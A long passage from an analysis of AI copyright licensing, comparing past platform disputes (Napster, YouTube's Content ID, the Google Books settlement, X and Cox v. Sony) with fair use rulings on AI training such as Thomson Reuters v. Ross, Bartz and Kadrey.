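To prove deception, a regulator needs a promise specific enough to be shown false. "Advancing AI safety research", one of the White House pledges, would be very hard to prove untrue. OpenAI made a much more specific pledge in July 2023, when it promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024. This is the clearest example of a leading developer dropping a safety promise, and it is among the evidence in the eight states' deception suit against OpenAI. OpenAI could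 argue that making a promise sincerely and later changing plans is not deception. The states would then need evidence of what its executives intended in 2023.

Legislators can also turn a voluntary practice into a duty. In the White House pledges, companies promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and pictures and tools to recognise their own output. California passed a law in 2024 that requires large providers to offer a free detection tool. EU rules requiring machine-readable marks on AI-generated content began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that had already built marking tools had less to change. Early volunteers can also influence the technical standards. Of the eight companies in Wang and colleagues' study that make sound or pictures, six sit on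 the steering committee of C2PA, the industry group that writes the main standard for labelling where content came from.

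## Earlier platform disputes: file sharing, YouTube and Google Books

Most deals between AI developers and copyright owners are less than three years old, so their long-term effects are still unknown. Older internet disputes offer some evidence, because enough time has passed to see who benefited. Record labels sued the file-sharing service Napster in 1999, authors and publishers sued Google over scanned books in 2005, and the media company Viacom sued YouTube in 2007. All three disputes led to attempts at a private deal.

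### Napster

Napster's users kept songs on their own computers, and the company's servers held an index of who had what. When someone searched for a title, the servers pointed them to a user who had it, and the song passed directly between the two users' computers. In February 2001 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Napster was probably liable for its users' infringement, because the company knew about the infringement, profited from it and could have used the index to block it. Judge Marilyn Patel then ordered Napster to block the songs that the labels identified. Users got round the filter by misspelling artists' names, and Napster went offline that July.

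Napster had tried to get licences before then. In October 2000 Bertelsmann, the German owner of the record label BMG, agreed to lend Napster money to build a paid service. In February 2001 Napster offered the labels $1 billion over five years, and they refused. Napster had almost no revenue, which made the offer hard to take seriously. The labels were also planning their own services. Universal and Sony owned pressplay, and Warner, EMI and BMG were partners in MusicNet.

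Napster signed a licence with MusicNet, but the contract temporarily barred it from making separate deals with the labels. Judge Patel thought this suspicious enough to let Napster look for evidence that the labels had misused their copyrights. Napster went bankrupt in 2002, before she could rule on the issue, and the software company Roxio bought its name and technology for about $5 million.

The labels' own services did badly. Neither offered all the major labels' music at first, and subscribers lost most of their downloads when they stopped paying. In 2003 Apple opened a shop that sold songs from all the major labels for 99 cents each, and it soon dominated legal downloads. Spotify later did the same for streaming. The labels earned royalties from both and took shares in Spotify, but technology companies they had never sued controlled the services and access to customers.

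Closing Napster did not end file sharing. Users moved to programs such as Grokster, which had no central index that a judge could order the company to filter. The Supreme Court held Grokster liable in 2005, partly because it had marketed its software to Napster's users, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). By 2014 US revenue from recorded music was about half what it had been in 1999. The labels' victory over Napster had not protected their income, though piracy was only one cause of the decline, since people could now buy one song instead of an album.

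After its deal with Napster failed, Bertelsmann, the service's main backer, also faced accusations from Universal, Warner and a group of music publishers that its loans had kept an infringing service alive. Between 2006 and 2007, Bertelsmann agreed to pay them $300 million in total.

### Viacom's suit against YouTube

YouTube had a defence that Napster could not rely on. In 1998 Congress created a safe harbour for websites that store files for their users. Such a site owes no damages for its users' infringement if it meets certain conditions. It must promptly remove a file when the copyright owner sends a notice or when it otherwise learns that the file infringes. It must also close the accounts of repeat infringers, and it must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

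Viacom, which owned MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube and its new owner, Google, for $1 billion in March 2007. Viacom had good evidence that YouTube's founders knew the site hosted copyrighted material. The Second Circuit's *Viacom Int'l, Inc., Football Ass'n Premier League Ltd. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012) describes staff surveys that estimated 75–80% of YouTube's streams contained such material. In one 2005 email, co-founder Steve Chen argued for leaving up a CNN clip until the network's lawyers complained.

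The court held that general knowledge of this kind does not remove the safe harbour. A site has to know about specific infringing files, or about facts that would make a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. The judges reasoned that a site can promptly remove only the files it can identify. They sent the case back because a jury might find that the emails showed such knowledge of particular clips.

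Other copyright owners, including football's Premier League, complained that YouTube gave its matching tools only to chosen partners. The Second Circuit also rejected this argument, reasoning that the law does not require a site to monitor uploads, so YouTube could restrict its own search technology without losing its legal protection. Owners who wanted the tools would have to negotiate for access.

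The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013. Viacom appealed, then settled in March 2014, a few days before the hearing. Managing IP's *Google and Viacom settle long-running copyright dispute over YouTube* cites a Reuters report that no money changed hands.

### The 2007 principles

While the case was starting, other companies tried to agree on industry-wide rules. In October 2007 Disney, Viacom, CBS, Fox, NBC, Microsoft, MySpace, Dailymotion and the video site Veoh announced principles for services that host users' videos, according to EDRi's *Some Internet and media companies push for principles on user content* (2007). Google did not sign. YouTube called such mandates "generally a bad idea", according to the legal news service Out-Law.

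Under the UGC (user-generated content) Principles, services were to install effective filters by the end of 2007. Copyright owners would supply reference copies of their works, and services would block any matching upload before it appeared, unless the owner chose otherwise. Services had to do this for every owner, including those they had no business relationship with. In return, owners were not to sue a service that followed all the principles in good faith, even if some infringing videos remained.

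The text stated that it created no legally binding rights or obligations. It also did not apply to companies that had not signed, including Sony, Time Warner and Paramount. The principles had little lasting effect, partly because the video services that joined lost out to YouTube, which did not join.

### How Content ID works

YouTube launched its own system, now called Content ID, in the same month. It had promised Warner Music an identification system in September 2006 in return for a licence to host Warner's videos, so Viacom's suit can't be the only reason for the launch. But the suit made the system more valuable to YouTube, and Viacom did not seek damages for the period after the system was running.

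Suppose a couple uploads a wedding video in which a hit song plays for two minutes.

1. Before the upload, the record label has given YouTube a reference copy of the song, listed the countries where it owns the rights and chosen what should happen to matches.
2. YouTube has turned the reference copy into a fingerprint.
3. YouTube fingerprints the couple's video and compares it with the database. It can also recognise a melody, so a cover version by the wedding band might match too.
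4. If it finds a match, YouTube automatically makes a claim on the video and applies the label's choice. The label can block the video, track it (see how many people watch it and where) or monetise it, which means taking the advertising revenue. The choice can differ between countries.
5. The couple can accept the claim, remove the song or dispute the claim. The label then has 30 days to respond, and its claim lapses if it does nothing.
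6. If the label rejects the dispute, the couple can usually appeal. The label then has seven days to give up or send a formal legal request to remove the video. A valid request also puts a strike against the couple's channel, and three strikes can close it.
7. The couple can answer with a formal counter-notice. YouTube then restores the video unless the label sues.

According to *Learn about Content ID claims*, YouTube blocks a vertical video between one and three minutes long while it has an active claim, whatever the copyright owner chose.

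Content ID handled 2.5 billion claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Owners chose to monetise more than 90% of them, and by the end of 2024 they had earned over $12 billion from the system. The safe harbour only lets owners have a video removed, whereas Content ID also lets them leave it up and earn advertising money, of which YouTube keeps a share. This probably explains why YouTube kept the system after winning in court.

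### Wrongful claims

Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the claims made in 2025, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. They therefore overturned about 8.7 million claims, or one in every 290 made. This is not the error rate, because some owners let a valid claim lapse when it isn't worth their time, and many uploaders don't dispute a bad one because they earn nothing from the video or fear a strike. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage at which the owner had to sue or give up, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, so courts decide almost none of these disputes.

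Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, tested YouTube's Content ID by uploading several thousand private videos containing music whose copyright status they knew. Content ID claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed. They blame the wrongful claims on copyright trolls, people who claim works they don't own in order to collect money. They also found that Content ID ignored differences in copyright protection between countries and protected major labels' music better than independent labels' music.

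The 45% figure for wrongful claims applies to test videos that the researchers chose because no claim on them would be valid. Ordinary uploads contain many more current hits, so the share of all claims that are wrong is probably much lower. The figure for missed claims may also include music whose owners chose not to use the system. Bechtold and colleagues nevertheless attribute the imbalance mainly to YouTube's rules on who gets access, not to its matching technology.

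Those rules are strict. In 2025 only 7,626 rights holders had access to Content ID, and 4,454 of them used it. They made over 99% of all copyright claims and removal requests on YouTube. Smaller owners can pay an intermediary that has access, search for copies with a simpler tool, or send removal requests one at a time through a public web form. YouTube says it limits access because of the risk of abuse, and it has some evidence. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* found that attempted abuse was ten times more common on that form than in the tools with limited access.

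Content ID also has the same weakness as a filter that blocks parodies of Batman, since it matches a critic's ten-second clip of a song as readily as a pirated copy. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017), a law review article, warns that automated systems may burden fair use and other lawful speech. But it adds that platforms may accept some kinds of content more readily if they can detect infringement.

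### Hosts that could not build the same

Google had invested more than $100 million in Content ID by 2018, according to its *Protecting what we love about the internet*. The company later put the cost of all its copyright tools at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Veoh, a smaller video site, had raised about $70 million from investors. It met the safe harbour's conditions and licensed a filter from another company. Universal Music sued it in September 2007, a month before the principles were announced, and continued the suit after Veoh signed them. Veoh won in the trial court in 2009, went bankrupt in February 2010 and won on appeal in 2011. Its advertising business was also weak, so the suit was not the only cause of the bankruptcy. But Veoh could not pay for seven years of litigation, as YouTube could out of Google's profits.

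The law did not require either company to build a filter. The EU came close to requiring one in 2019, when it made large platforms liable for users' uploads unless they make their best efforts to get licences and block works that owners identify. It set lighter duties for services less than three years old with annual turnover under €10 million. EU lawmakers therefore accepted that a duty designed for YouTube could shut out new competitors.

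### The Google Books settlement

Google began scanning the collections of large libraries in 2004 without asking the copyright owners. People could search the full text, but for most books still in copyright they saw only a few short extracts. The Authors Guild and five publishers sued in 2005, and in October 2008 they announced a class settlement with Google, which was revised a year later.

Google agreed to pay $125 million, including at least $60 for each book it had already scanned and the cost of setting up a registry to find copyright owners and pay them. Google could also sell online access to whole books, individually or through library subscriptions, and would pay 63% of the revenue to the owners. It needed the owner's permission to do this for books still on sale, but could include out-of-print books unless the owner objected.

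Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011. He reasoned that the lawsuit was about scanning and short extracts, but the deal would have let Google sell entire books. It would also have reversed the normal rule that users must get the copyright owner's permission first. About 6,800 class members had opted out, an unusually high number.

### What only Google would have got

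Chin's objection on competition grounds concerned books whose owners nobody could find. Millions of books are out of print but still in copyright. If the author has died and the publisher has closed, a company that wants a licence may have nobody to ask. A class settlement avoids this problem because it binds class members who never respond.

The settlement would therefore have given Google a right that no competitor could have bought. The registry could have licensed books to Amazon or Microsoft only if the books' owners had come forward. To get the rest, a competitor would have had to scan millions of books without permission, wait for a class action and hope to settle it on similar terms. Chin wrote that this would give Google "a de facto monopoly over unclaimed works". He also thought it would strengthen Google's position in online search, because other search engines could not have searched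 the same books.

The US Department of Justice had raised similar concerns. The parties had already dropped a clause in the first version that would have guaranteed Google terms at least as good as any competitor's for ten years. That change helped competitors that wanted to license books with known owners, but it didn't help them license unclaimed books.

The case went on, and in 2013 Chin ruled that scanning the books for search and showing short extracts were fair use. The Second Circuit agreed in 2015. The law professors Lemley and Noti-Victor point out that the ruling was possible only because Chin had rejected the settlement. The ruling covers anyone who builds a similar search tool, while the settlement would have covered only Google.

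However, readers never got the online library of out-of-print books, because fair use did not extend to selling whole works. Authors lost the $60 payments and the share of revenue. Other companies were also free to scan books, but Microsoft had closed its own scanning project in 2008, and no other company has built a comparable search service since. The ruling was most valuable to companies outside the dispute, including AI developers, which now cite it to defend their training.

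### X, the music publishers and Cox v. Sony

A 2023 lawsuit against X, formerly Twitter, shows how a weaker legal threat affects bargaining. Seventeen music publishers sued the company because its users posted songs without a licence. They wanted more than $250 million for nearly 1,700 works, close to the maximum of $150,000 per work. They pointed out that TikTok, Facebook and YouTube all paid for music.

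Judge Aleta Trauger dismissed most of the case in 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s X, Major Labels End Dispute Over Music on Social-Media Platform* (2026). She left only part of the claim for contributory infringement, which means helping or encouraging someone else to infringe. In January 2026 X sued the publishers in Texas under antitrust law, accusing them of refusing to negotiate individually so they could force X to license their songs together at inflated rates. A company that wins such a case can recover three times its losses.

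On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed contributory infringement in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Music companies had won $1 billion from Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were repeatedly downloading pirated music. The justices unanimously overturned the verdict. Seven of them held that a company is liable for contributory infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, so knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough.

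In July X and the publishers asked both courts to dismiss their cases permanently. They did not say whether they had settled or whether X had agreed to pay for music. The timing suggests that *Cox* mattered, since it undermined the publishers' only remaining claim. In terms of the settlement model, this sharply reduced their chance of winning. X's antitrust suit gave them another reason to stop, because it exposed them to possible damages.

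*Cox* will probably reduce what other platforms pay for their users' infringement, at least in the United States. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, warned that internet providers now have little reason to follow the safe harbour's rules, because they hardly need its protection. By contrast, the law professors Cotropia and Gibson (2026) call the decision "a welcome corrective for copyright law" in *Getting Online Copyright Right*.

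Sotomayor's warning applies less to YouTube than to internet providers. Under a separate rule, a platform can still be liable if it profits directly from infringement that it could stop. Cox escaped that rule in the lower court because its customers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. A site that sells advertising next to pirated videos would find that argument harder to make. YouTube would also still have to obey European law, and its Content ID system earns money.

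### What does not carry over to AI

The biggest difference is that AI developers themselves copy books, songs and articles when they gather training data. YouTube's users chose and uploaded the videos, and Congress had protected sites that stored them. The safe harbour for stored files covers infringement that results from storing material at a user's direction, so it does not protect AI developers' copying. *Cox* doesn't help them either, because it concerns liability for what other people do. If a court rejects a developer's fair use defence, the developer has no other defence comparable to YouTube's safe harbour.

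YouTube had removed all the disputed clips by the time the judge first ruled. AI developers can't fix the problem the same way, because they can delete a song from their files but can't easily remove it from a trained model. Copyright owners therefore have more to gain from a licence or a payment than from sending takedown notices.

According to the Congressional Research Service, *Cox* makes it more difficult to hold AI companies responsible when their users generate infringing material. Copyright owners will therefore try to show that the company itself made the copy. Some US courts have decided who made a copy by asking who pressed the button, a test that would favour developers, since users write the prompts. Copyhype (2026), a blog on copyright law, argues that courts should drop this test and hold the companies that design and run automated systems responsible too.

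The argument is stronger against an AI developer than against a video host, because a person who uploads a film to YouTube already has the film, while a person who asks an image generator for Batman supplies one word and the model produces the drawing. Midjourney's claim that its users are responsible will test this distinction.

Content ID's method of payment is also hard to apply to generated music. It works because a match identifies a particular song with a known owner. Most generated songs match no single recording, although the model learned from millions, so there is no obvious owner to pay. A training licence therefore has to rely on a formula, such as a label's share of the music supplied, and the result depends on bargaining. Grounding is closer to YouTube's situation, because each use involves an identifiable article. Music generators still use fingerprints to catch near-copies.

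### What does carry over

A private system can outlast the legal threat that helped create it. YouTube won its case and still runs Content ID almost 20 years after launching it, because the system brings in revenue and keeps the company on good terms with record labels and film studios. AI developers may likewise keep their licences for live news and popular music even if courts accept fair use for training. They have less reason to keep measures that only cost them money, unless a contract or court order requires them.

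Private systems also tend to serve owners who are large enough to negotiate. Content ID gives a few thousand companies a tool that hundreds of thousands of smaller owners can't use directly. AI licensing deals likewise go mostly to national newspapers rather than local ones. X's lawsuit is a warning for smaller owners that try to bargain as a group, because in the United States a joint refusal to license except on common terms can lead to an antitrust claim. Voluntary schemes are safer if members can still make their own deals.

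The rejection of Google's settlement is a useful precedent for class actions against AI developers. A settlement that licensed future training on every book in a class, including books with no known owner, would raise the problem Chin identified. Anthropic's settlement avoids this problem by releasing only past claims on a fixed list of works. But Chin could block Google's deal only because class settlements need a judge's approval, which the licences that OpenAI, Google and Amazon sign with individual publishers do not.

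Napster's history may help explain why Universal and Warner licensed Udio, and Warner licensed Suno, instead of trying to close them. The labels closed Napster without a good service to replace it, and its users moved to programs that were harder to control. Similarly, if a court shut down Suno, some of its users would probably move to open models run on their own computers, where no company could limit downloads or block a singer's name.

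## How licences change the law of fair use

A licence binds only the companies that sign it, but it can weaken the legal position of other developers. Judges deciding whether copying is fair use consider whether it harms the market for the work. If some developers pay for permission to train on copyrighted work, copyright owners can argue that those who don't pay are harming the market for training licences.

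### How a cautious payment becomes a duty to pay

Suppose a developer wants to train on 100,000 books and thinks it has a 90% chance of proving that this is fair use. If it loses, it would owe $75 million, the ordinary minimum of $750 a book. A trial would cost it $5 million whether it wins or loses.

1. The publishers offer a licence at $100 a book, or $10 million. Refusing has an expected cost of $12.5 million, which is 10% of $75 million plus the $5 million for the trial. The developer pays, though it would probably have won.
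2. Other developers make the same calculation and pay too. The publishers now have a price, a set of signed contracts and a record of sales.
3. One developer refuses and goes to trial. The publishers show the judge the contracts and argue that the refusal cost them $10 million. The judge counts that as harm under the fourth factor, which tips the case against the developer.
4. Lawyers for the next developer put its chance of losing at 40%. Refusing now has an expected cost of $35 million, so the publishers can charge up to $350 a book.

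The developers in this example paid because they feared a trial, and the judge took their payments as a sign that the use normally requires permission.

The law professor James Gibson described this loop in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (Yale Law Journal, 2007). He argued that because fair use is vague and the penalties for guessing wrong are severe, cautious companies buy licences they may not need. Film-makers, for instance, routinely clear the rights to posters and other objects that appear briefly on screen. Over time, copyright owners gain rights that neither Congress nor any judge set out to give them. Companies need not intend this either, though some may welcome it.

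In 1997, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled in a case about a poster of a quilt by the artist Faith Ringgold. The television channel BET had broadcast a comedy episode in which the poster hung on the wall, visible for less than half a minute in total. A trial judge called this fair use, but the appeals court revived the case, partly because Ringgold could point to a market for licensing her work as set decoration.

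### Photocopies at Texaco

The leading case on lost licence fees is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1994. The oil company Texaco subscribed to scientific journals and let its 400 to 500 researchers photocopy articles for their files. Publishers sued, and the two sides agreed to try the case on the files of one scientist, who had copied eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*.

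The evidence about lost subscriptions did not strongly favour either side. But since 1978 companies could buy photocopying licences from the Copyright Clearance Center, a non-profit that collects fees for publishers and authors. Two of the three judges counted the fees Texaco had not paid as harm to the publishers' market and ruled against the company. They reasoned that copying is less fair when the user has an easy way to pay for it.

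The majority knew that counting lost licence fees could make any unpaid use look harmful. It therefore counted only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets. Judge Dennis Jacobs argued in dissent that a real market in photocopying licences would develop only if courts rejected defences like Texaco's. The following year Texaco settled for a seven-figure sum and agreed to buy the Center's licences for five years, so the ruling enlarged the market that the majority had relied on.

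Once some users paid for licences, others found it harder to defend unpaid copying as fair use. In 1996 the Sixth Circuit, a US appeals court, heard a case against a Michigan copy shop that sold students packs of photocopied readings without paying the publishers, although most of its competitors did pay. By eight votes to five, the judges counted the unpaid fees against the shop.

### The circularity objection

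Critics of the *Texaco* ruling say its reasoning is circular. A copyright owner loses a licence fee only if the law requires the user to buy a licence, which is what a fair use case is supposed to decide. People who rely on fair use pay no licence fee, so if unpaid fees always counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the owner. The Supreme Court repeated this warning in 2021, when it held that Google could reuse part of Oracle's Java software in its Android phones.

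The best argument for letting judges consider how easily a user could have paid is that a working licence scheme weakens one justification for fair use. The law professor Wendy Gordon argued in 1982 that fair use allows some valuable copying that would never happen if every user had to find and bargain with every owner. The argument for considering licences is persuasive for photocopied readings, because students want the articles for the same reason as any other reader. It is much less persuasive for parody or criticism, where the owner may refuse to sell a licence at any price.

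In several important cases, courts have refused to count lost fees:

- The rap group 2 Live Crew asked for permission to parody the song "Oh, Pretty Woman" and offered to pay, but the publisher refused. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that the request did not count against the group, which might simply have wanted to avoid a lawsuit. It also held that the law recognises no market in licences for criticism.
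- A publisher printed small images of seven concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead after failing to agree a fee. In 2006 the Second Circuit ruled that this was fair use, although the publisher had paid other owners for images in the same book.
- University libraries made scanned books searchable. In 2014 the Second Circuit held that lost licence fees count only when the use substitutes for the original work, and it took a similar approach to Google's book scanning a year later.

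Together these cases suggest that lost fees count when the user wants the work for much the same purpose as a paying customer, but not when the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose. In the example of the 100,000 books, a judge who followed this rule would consider the publishers' contracts only after deciding that training was not transformative.

Existing licensing practices can count against a defendant under the first fair use factor, which concerns the purpose of the use, as well as the fourth. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, who also licensed her work to magazines. This was an important reason why the justices thought the two images served the same purpose.

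### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* in the trial court

The first AI ruling to count lost fees for training data involved a search engine. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions with short summaries of their legal points, called headnotes. Ross Intelligence built a rival that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court decisions. Its system only retrieved existing text, so it was not generative.

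Westlaw refused to license its headnotes to Ross because the two companies competed, according to the ABA Journal. Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question with good and bad answers, and the writers took thousands of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes.

In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left the fourth factor for a jury, partly because he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters would ever sell its headnotes as training data. In February 2025 he withdrew that opinion and ruled against Ross (Bibas, 2025). The new ruling found harm in two markets, "legal-research platforms" and "data to train legal AIs" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*). According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), Bibas thought it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had trained its own tools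 on the headnotes, because an effect on a potential market for training data "is enough".

Fair use is a defence, so Ross had to prove that there was no such market. The law firm Skadden's summary, *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), explains that Ross lost the point for lack of evidence. This approach went further than *Texaco*, where the publishers were already selling licences, while Thomson Reuters had turned away the only customer the court knew about.

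On appeal, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had shown that a market existed by paying a third party, LegalEase, after failing to get a licence. Ross replied that no other company had used headnotes for AI, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The payment is weak evidence of a licensing market because Ross was buying memos, and LegalEase had no right to license the headnotes.

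Critics objected mainly to how Bibas treated Ross's purpose. The law professor Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, finds that Bibas gave little explanation of how Ross's copying differed from the intermediate copying that courts had allowed in earlier cases. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry blog, quotes a similar complaint from Authors Alliance. Courts had accepted plagiarism detectors and book search engines, which also copy whole texts without showing them to users.

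### Lost fees in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Four months after Bibas's ruling, two judges in California took the opposite view of training fees. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors argued that Anthropic had undercut an emerging market in training licences. Anthropic answered that negotiating with so many authors would cost more than the licences were worth. Judge William Alsup accepted that a market could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it.

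Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the authors' claim to lost training fees because it was circular. If a court counted lost fees for a transformative use, owners would win on the fourth factor in every case. Under this reasoning, it makes no difference how many licences other developers have signed.

The two judges disagreed about other kinds of harm. Chhabria criticised Alsup for "brushing aside" the damage that generative AI could do to the market for the works it learns from, and wrote that market harm matters more than the purpose of the copying. *Training on Trial* (2026), an article in the Journal of the Copyright Society, explains that *Kadrey* therefore left room for a claim that a flood of AI-written books could dilute the market, though the plaintiffs had too little evidence of it.

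Dilution avoids the circularity problem. A novelist who loses readers to AI-written novels loses sales whether or not the law requires a training licence. But proving dilution requires sales data or an economic study, which is harder to produce than a signed contract.

Evidence in *Kadrey* also shows that Meta saw a legal risk in buying licences. The company had discussed spending up to $100 million on them before it turned to shadow libraries. In messages that the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained, a Meta engineering director warned colleagues that licensing even one book would undermine the company's fair use strategy. A developer that expects to rely on fair use therefore has a reason to avoid licences that could be used as evidence against it.

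Copyright owners have the opposite incentive. Digital Content Next, a trade group for online publishers, argued in *The AI reckoning for publishers and platforms* (2025) that publishers demonstrate the importance of the fourth factor "with the signing of each new licensing deal". The Copyright Clearance Center, whose licences were decisive in *Texaco*, likewise expects each new AI agreement to make it harder for defendants to prove that no licensing market exists. It has a financial interest in that outcome because it sells licences that include AI rights.

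### The Third Circuit's ruling

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit affirmed Bibas's ruling, in the first decision by a US appeals court on whether training an AI system is fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judges held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Ross had shut down its service in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

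Direct competition was clearly one of the grounds. Montgomery-Reeves summarised the case by writing that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped that it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. The commentator Brinsa (2026) writes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the fourth factor went to Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market, and reports that the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

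There is less evidence that the court also relied on a market for training data. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes the judges as finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing", and adds that they did not think the absence of licences to outsiders disproved that a market existed. Thomson Reuters did claim harm to Westlaw's sales, to the headnotes' value as training material and to licensing in its *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025). The Association of American Publishers (2025) also told the court that a training market already existed and was growing.

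If the quotation is accurate, the court relied on both grounds. But Mills overstates the result by reporting a general rule that training is unfair wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The case concerned a competitor that had copied for nearly the same purpose, and such a broad rule would have gone well beyond those facts.

The table compares the four decisions on lost fees.

| Decision | Did the use serve a new purpose? | Lost training fees | Other harm to the market |
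|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross*, trial court, February 2025 | No | Court counted them | Ross competed with Westlaw |
| *Bartz*, June 2025 | Yes | Court refused to count them | Court rejected the theory of a flood of competing books |
| *Kadrey*, June 2025 | Yes | Court refused to count them | Court accepted dilution in principle, but authors lacked evidence |
| *Ross*, appeal, September 2026 | Barely | Court counted them, if Mills is right | Ross competed with Westlaw |

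The decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Both Californian judges thought that training a chatbot was highly transformative and refused to count the licence fees, while Bibas thought that Ross's use was not transformative and counted them. Both approaches fit the rule from the older cases, so the main disagreement is about when training serves a new purpose.

### What the ruling means for generative AI

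*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the Copyright Alliance's reading of the case. The worry has some basis, because the judges looked at the finished product rather than treating training as a new purpose in itself. A developer whose chatbot answers questions about the news or gives users song lyrics could face the same argument that Ross did.

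Dave Hansen, the director of Authors Alliance, argues in the group's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got the merger doctrine wrong before it reached fair use. Under this doctrine, copyright does not protect a text if there are only a few ways to express the idea in it. A headnote that closely follows a judge's statement of the law may be such a text. If Hansen is right, Ross needed no licence for those headnotes, and Thomson Reuters had no licence fees to lose.

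The court emphasised that Ross's system was not generative. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nevertheless expected other plaintiffs to test the court's reasoning almost immediately. The decision binds federal trial judges only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. The main suits against OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Suno are in New York, California and Massachusetts, where judges may follow the decision but don't have to.

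The first tests are likely to be Judge Eumi Lee's ruling on Claude and song lyrics, and Judge Sidney Stein's ruling in the newspapers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Neither judge had ruled by 24 October 2026.

Stein has to follow the Second Circuit, so both *Texaco* and the cases that limit it apply. The newspapers have far better evidence of a market than Thomson Reuters had, because OpenAI and Amazon have bought training rights from news publishers. If Stein decides that training is transformative, the rule from the concert-poster and library-scan cases would make those deals irrelevant. Otherwise, they would be evidence of an existing market with known buyers.

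The feedback between licensing deals and fair use rulings could be stronger for grounding than for training, because grounding is harder to call transformative and most recent news deals pay for it. A court could therefore find that training is fair use and still count lost grounding fees against a developer.

In a May 2025 report on generative AI, the US Copyright Office concluded that the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market, weighs against unlicensed training where licences are available or likely to become so, but that there is no market to harm where the barriers to licensing can't be overcome. Courts don't have to follow the report, but it gives copyright owners a reason to build licensing schemes, because having one would improve their position in court.

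Several companies are building licensing schemes. Tech Policy Press' *How the Emerging Market for AI Training Data Is Eroding Big Tech's 'Fair Use' Copyright Defense* describes agencies that sign up authors, photographers and video makers so that developers can license their works individually or in bundles. The article's author, who discloses having joined one of them, thinks HarperCollins's deal gives these agencies an idea of what books are worth. The agencies could come to do for books what the Copyright Clearance Center did for photocopies.

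### Whether a settlement creates a market

Lou argues that class settlements can themselves create a market, and calls this "procedural market-making". Anthropic's book settlement is the obvious test, because it listed the books, identified most of their owners and set a price per title, all of which a licensing market requires.

Anthropic had told Alsup that the transaction costs of bargaining with authors would be too high, yet owners claimed 91.3% of the listed works. Future plaintiffs can cite this as evidence that it is possible to identify and pay hundreds of thousands of book owners. However, these owners stood to receive about $3,000 a book, and they would have less reason to fill in a form for a licence fee of a few dollars. The list also leaves out unregistered books, and assembling it took a lawsuit and a court-approved administrator.

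The settlement is poor evidence of what developers pay for the right to train on books, because Anthropic paid for pirating them and got no licence for future training.

The price is also unreliable, because Anthropic would have faced a trial without the deal. In the 1889 patent case *Rude v. Westcott*, the Supreme Court held that a payment to settle an infringement claim can't be used to measure an invention's value, because people often pay to avoid litigation. In 2012, a federal appeals court warned that the pressure of a lawsuit can also distort patent licence fees.

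Federal evidence rules also bar a party from using a settlement to prove that the disputed claim was valid or how much it was worth. Judges disagree about how far this applies to a separate dispute with a different defendant, so an author suing another developer could still try to use Anthropic's payment as evidence.

The music settlements are better evidence, because Universal and Warner sold Udio licences to train on their music as well as ending their lawsuits. But the sums are secret, and the pending suits gave Udio another reason to pay.

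The most useful evidence would be licences that developers bought with no lawsuit pending, for text they could have scraped for free. HarperCollins's deal comes closer to this than Anthropic's settlement. Even then, a judge would need to know how much of the fee was for permission to train and how much was for clean files.

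## Whether the deals protect large incumbents

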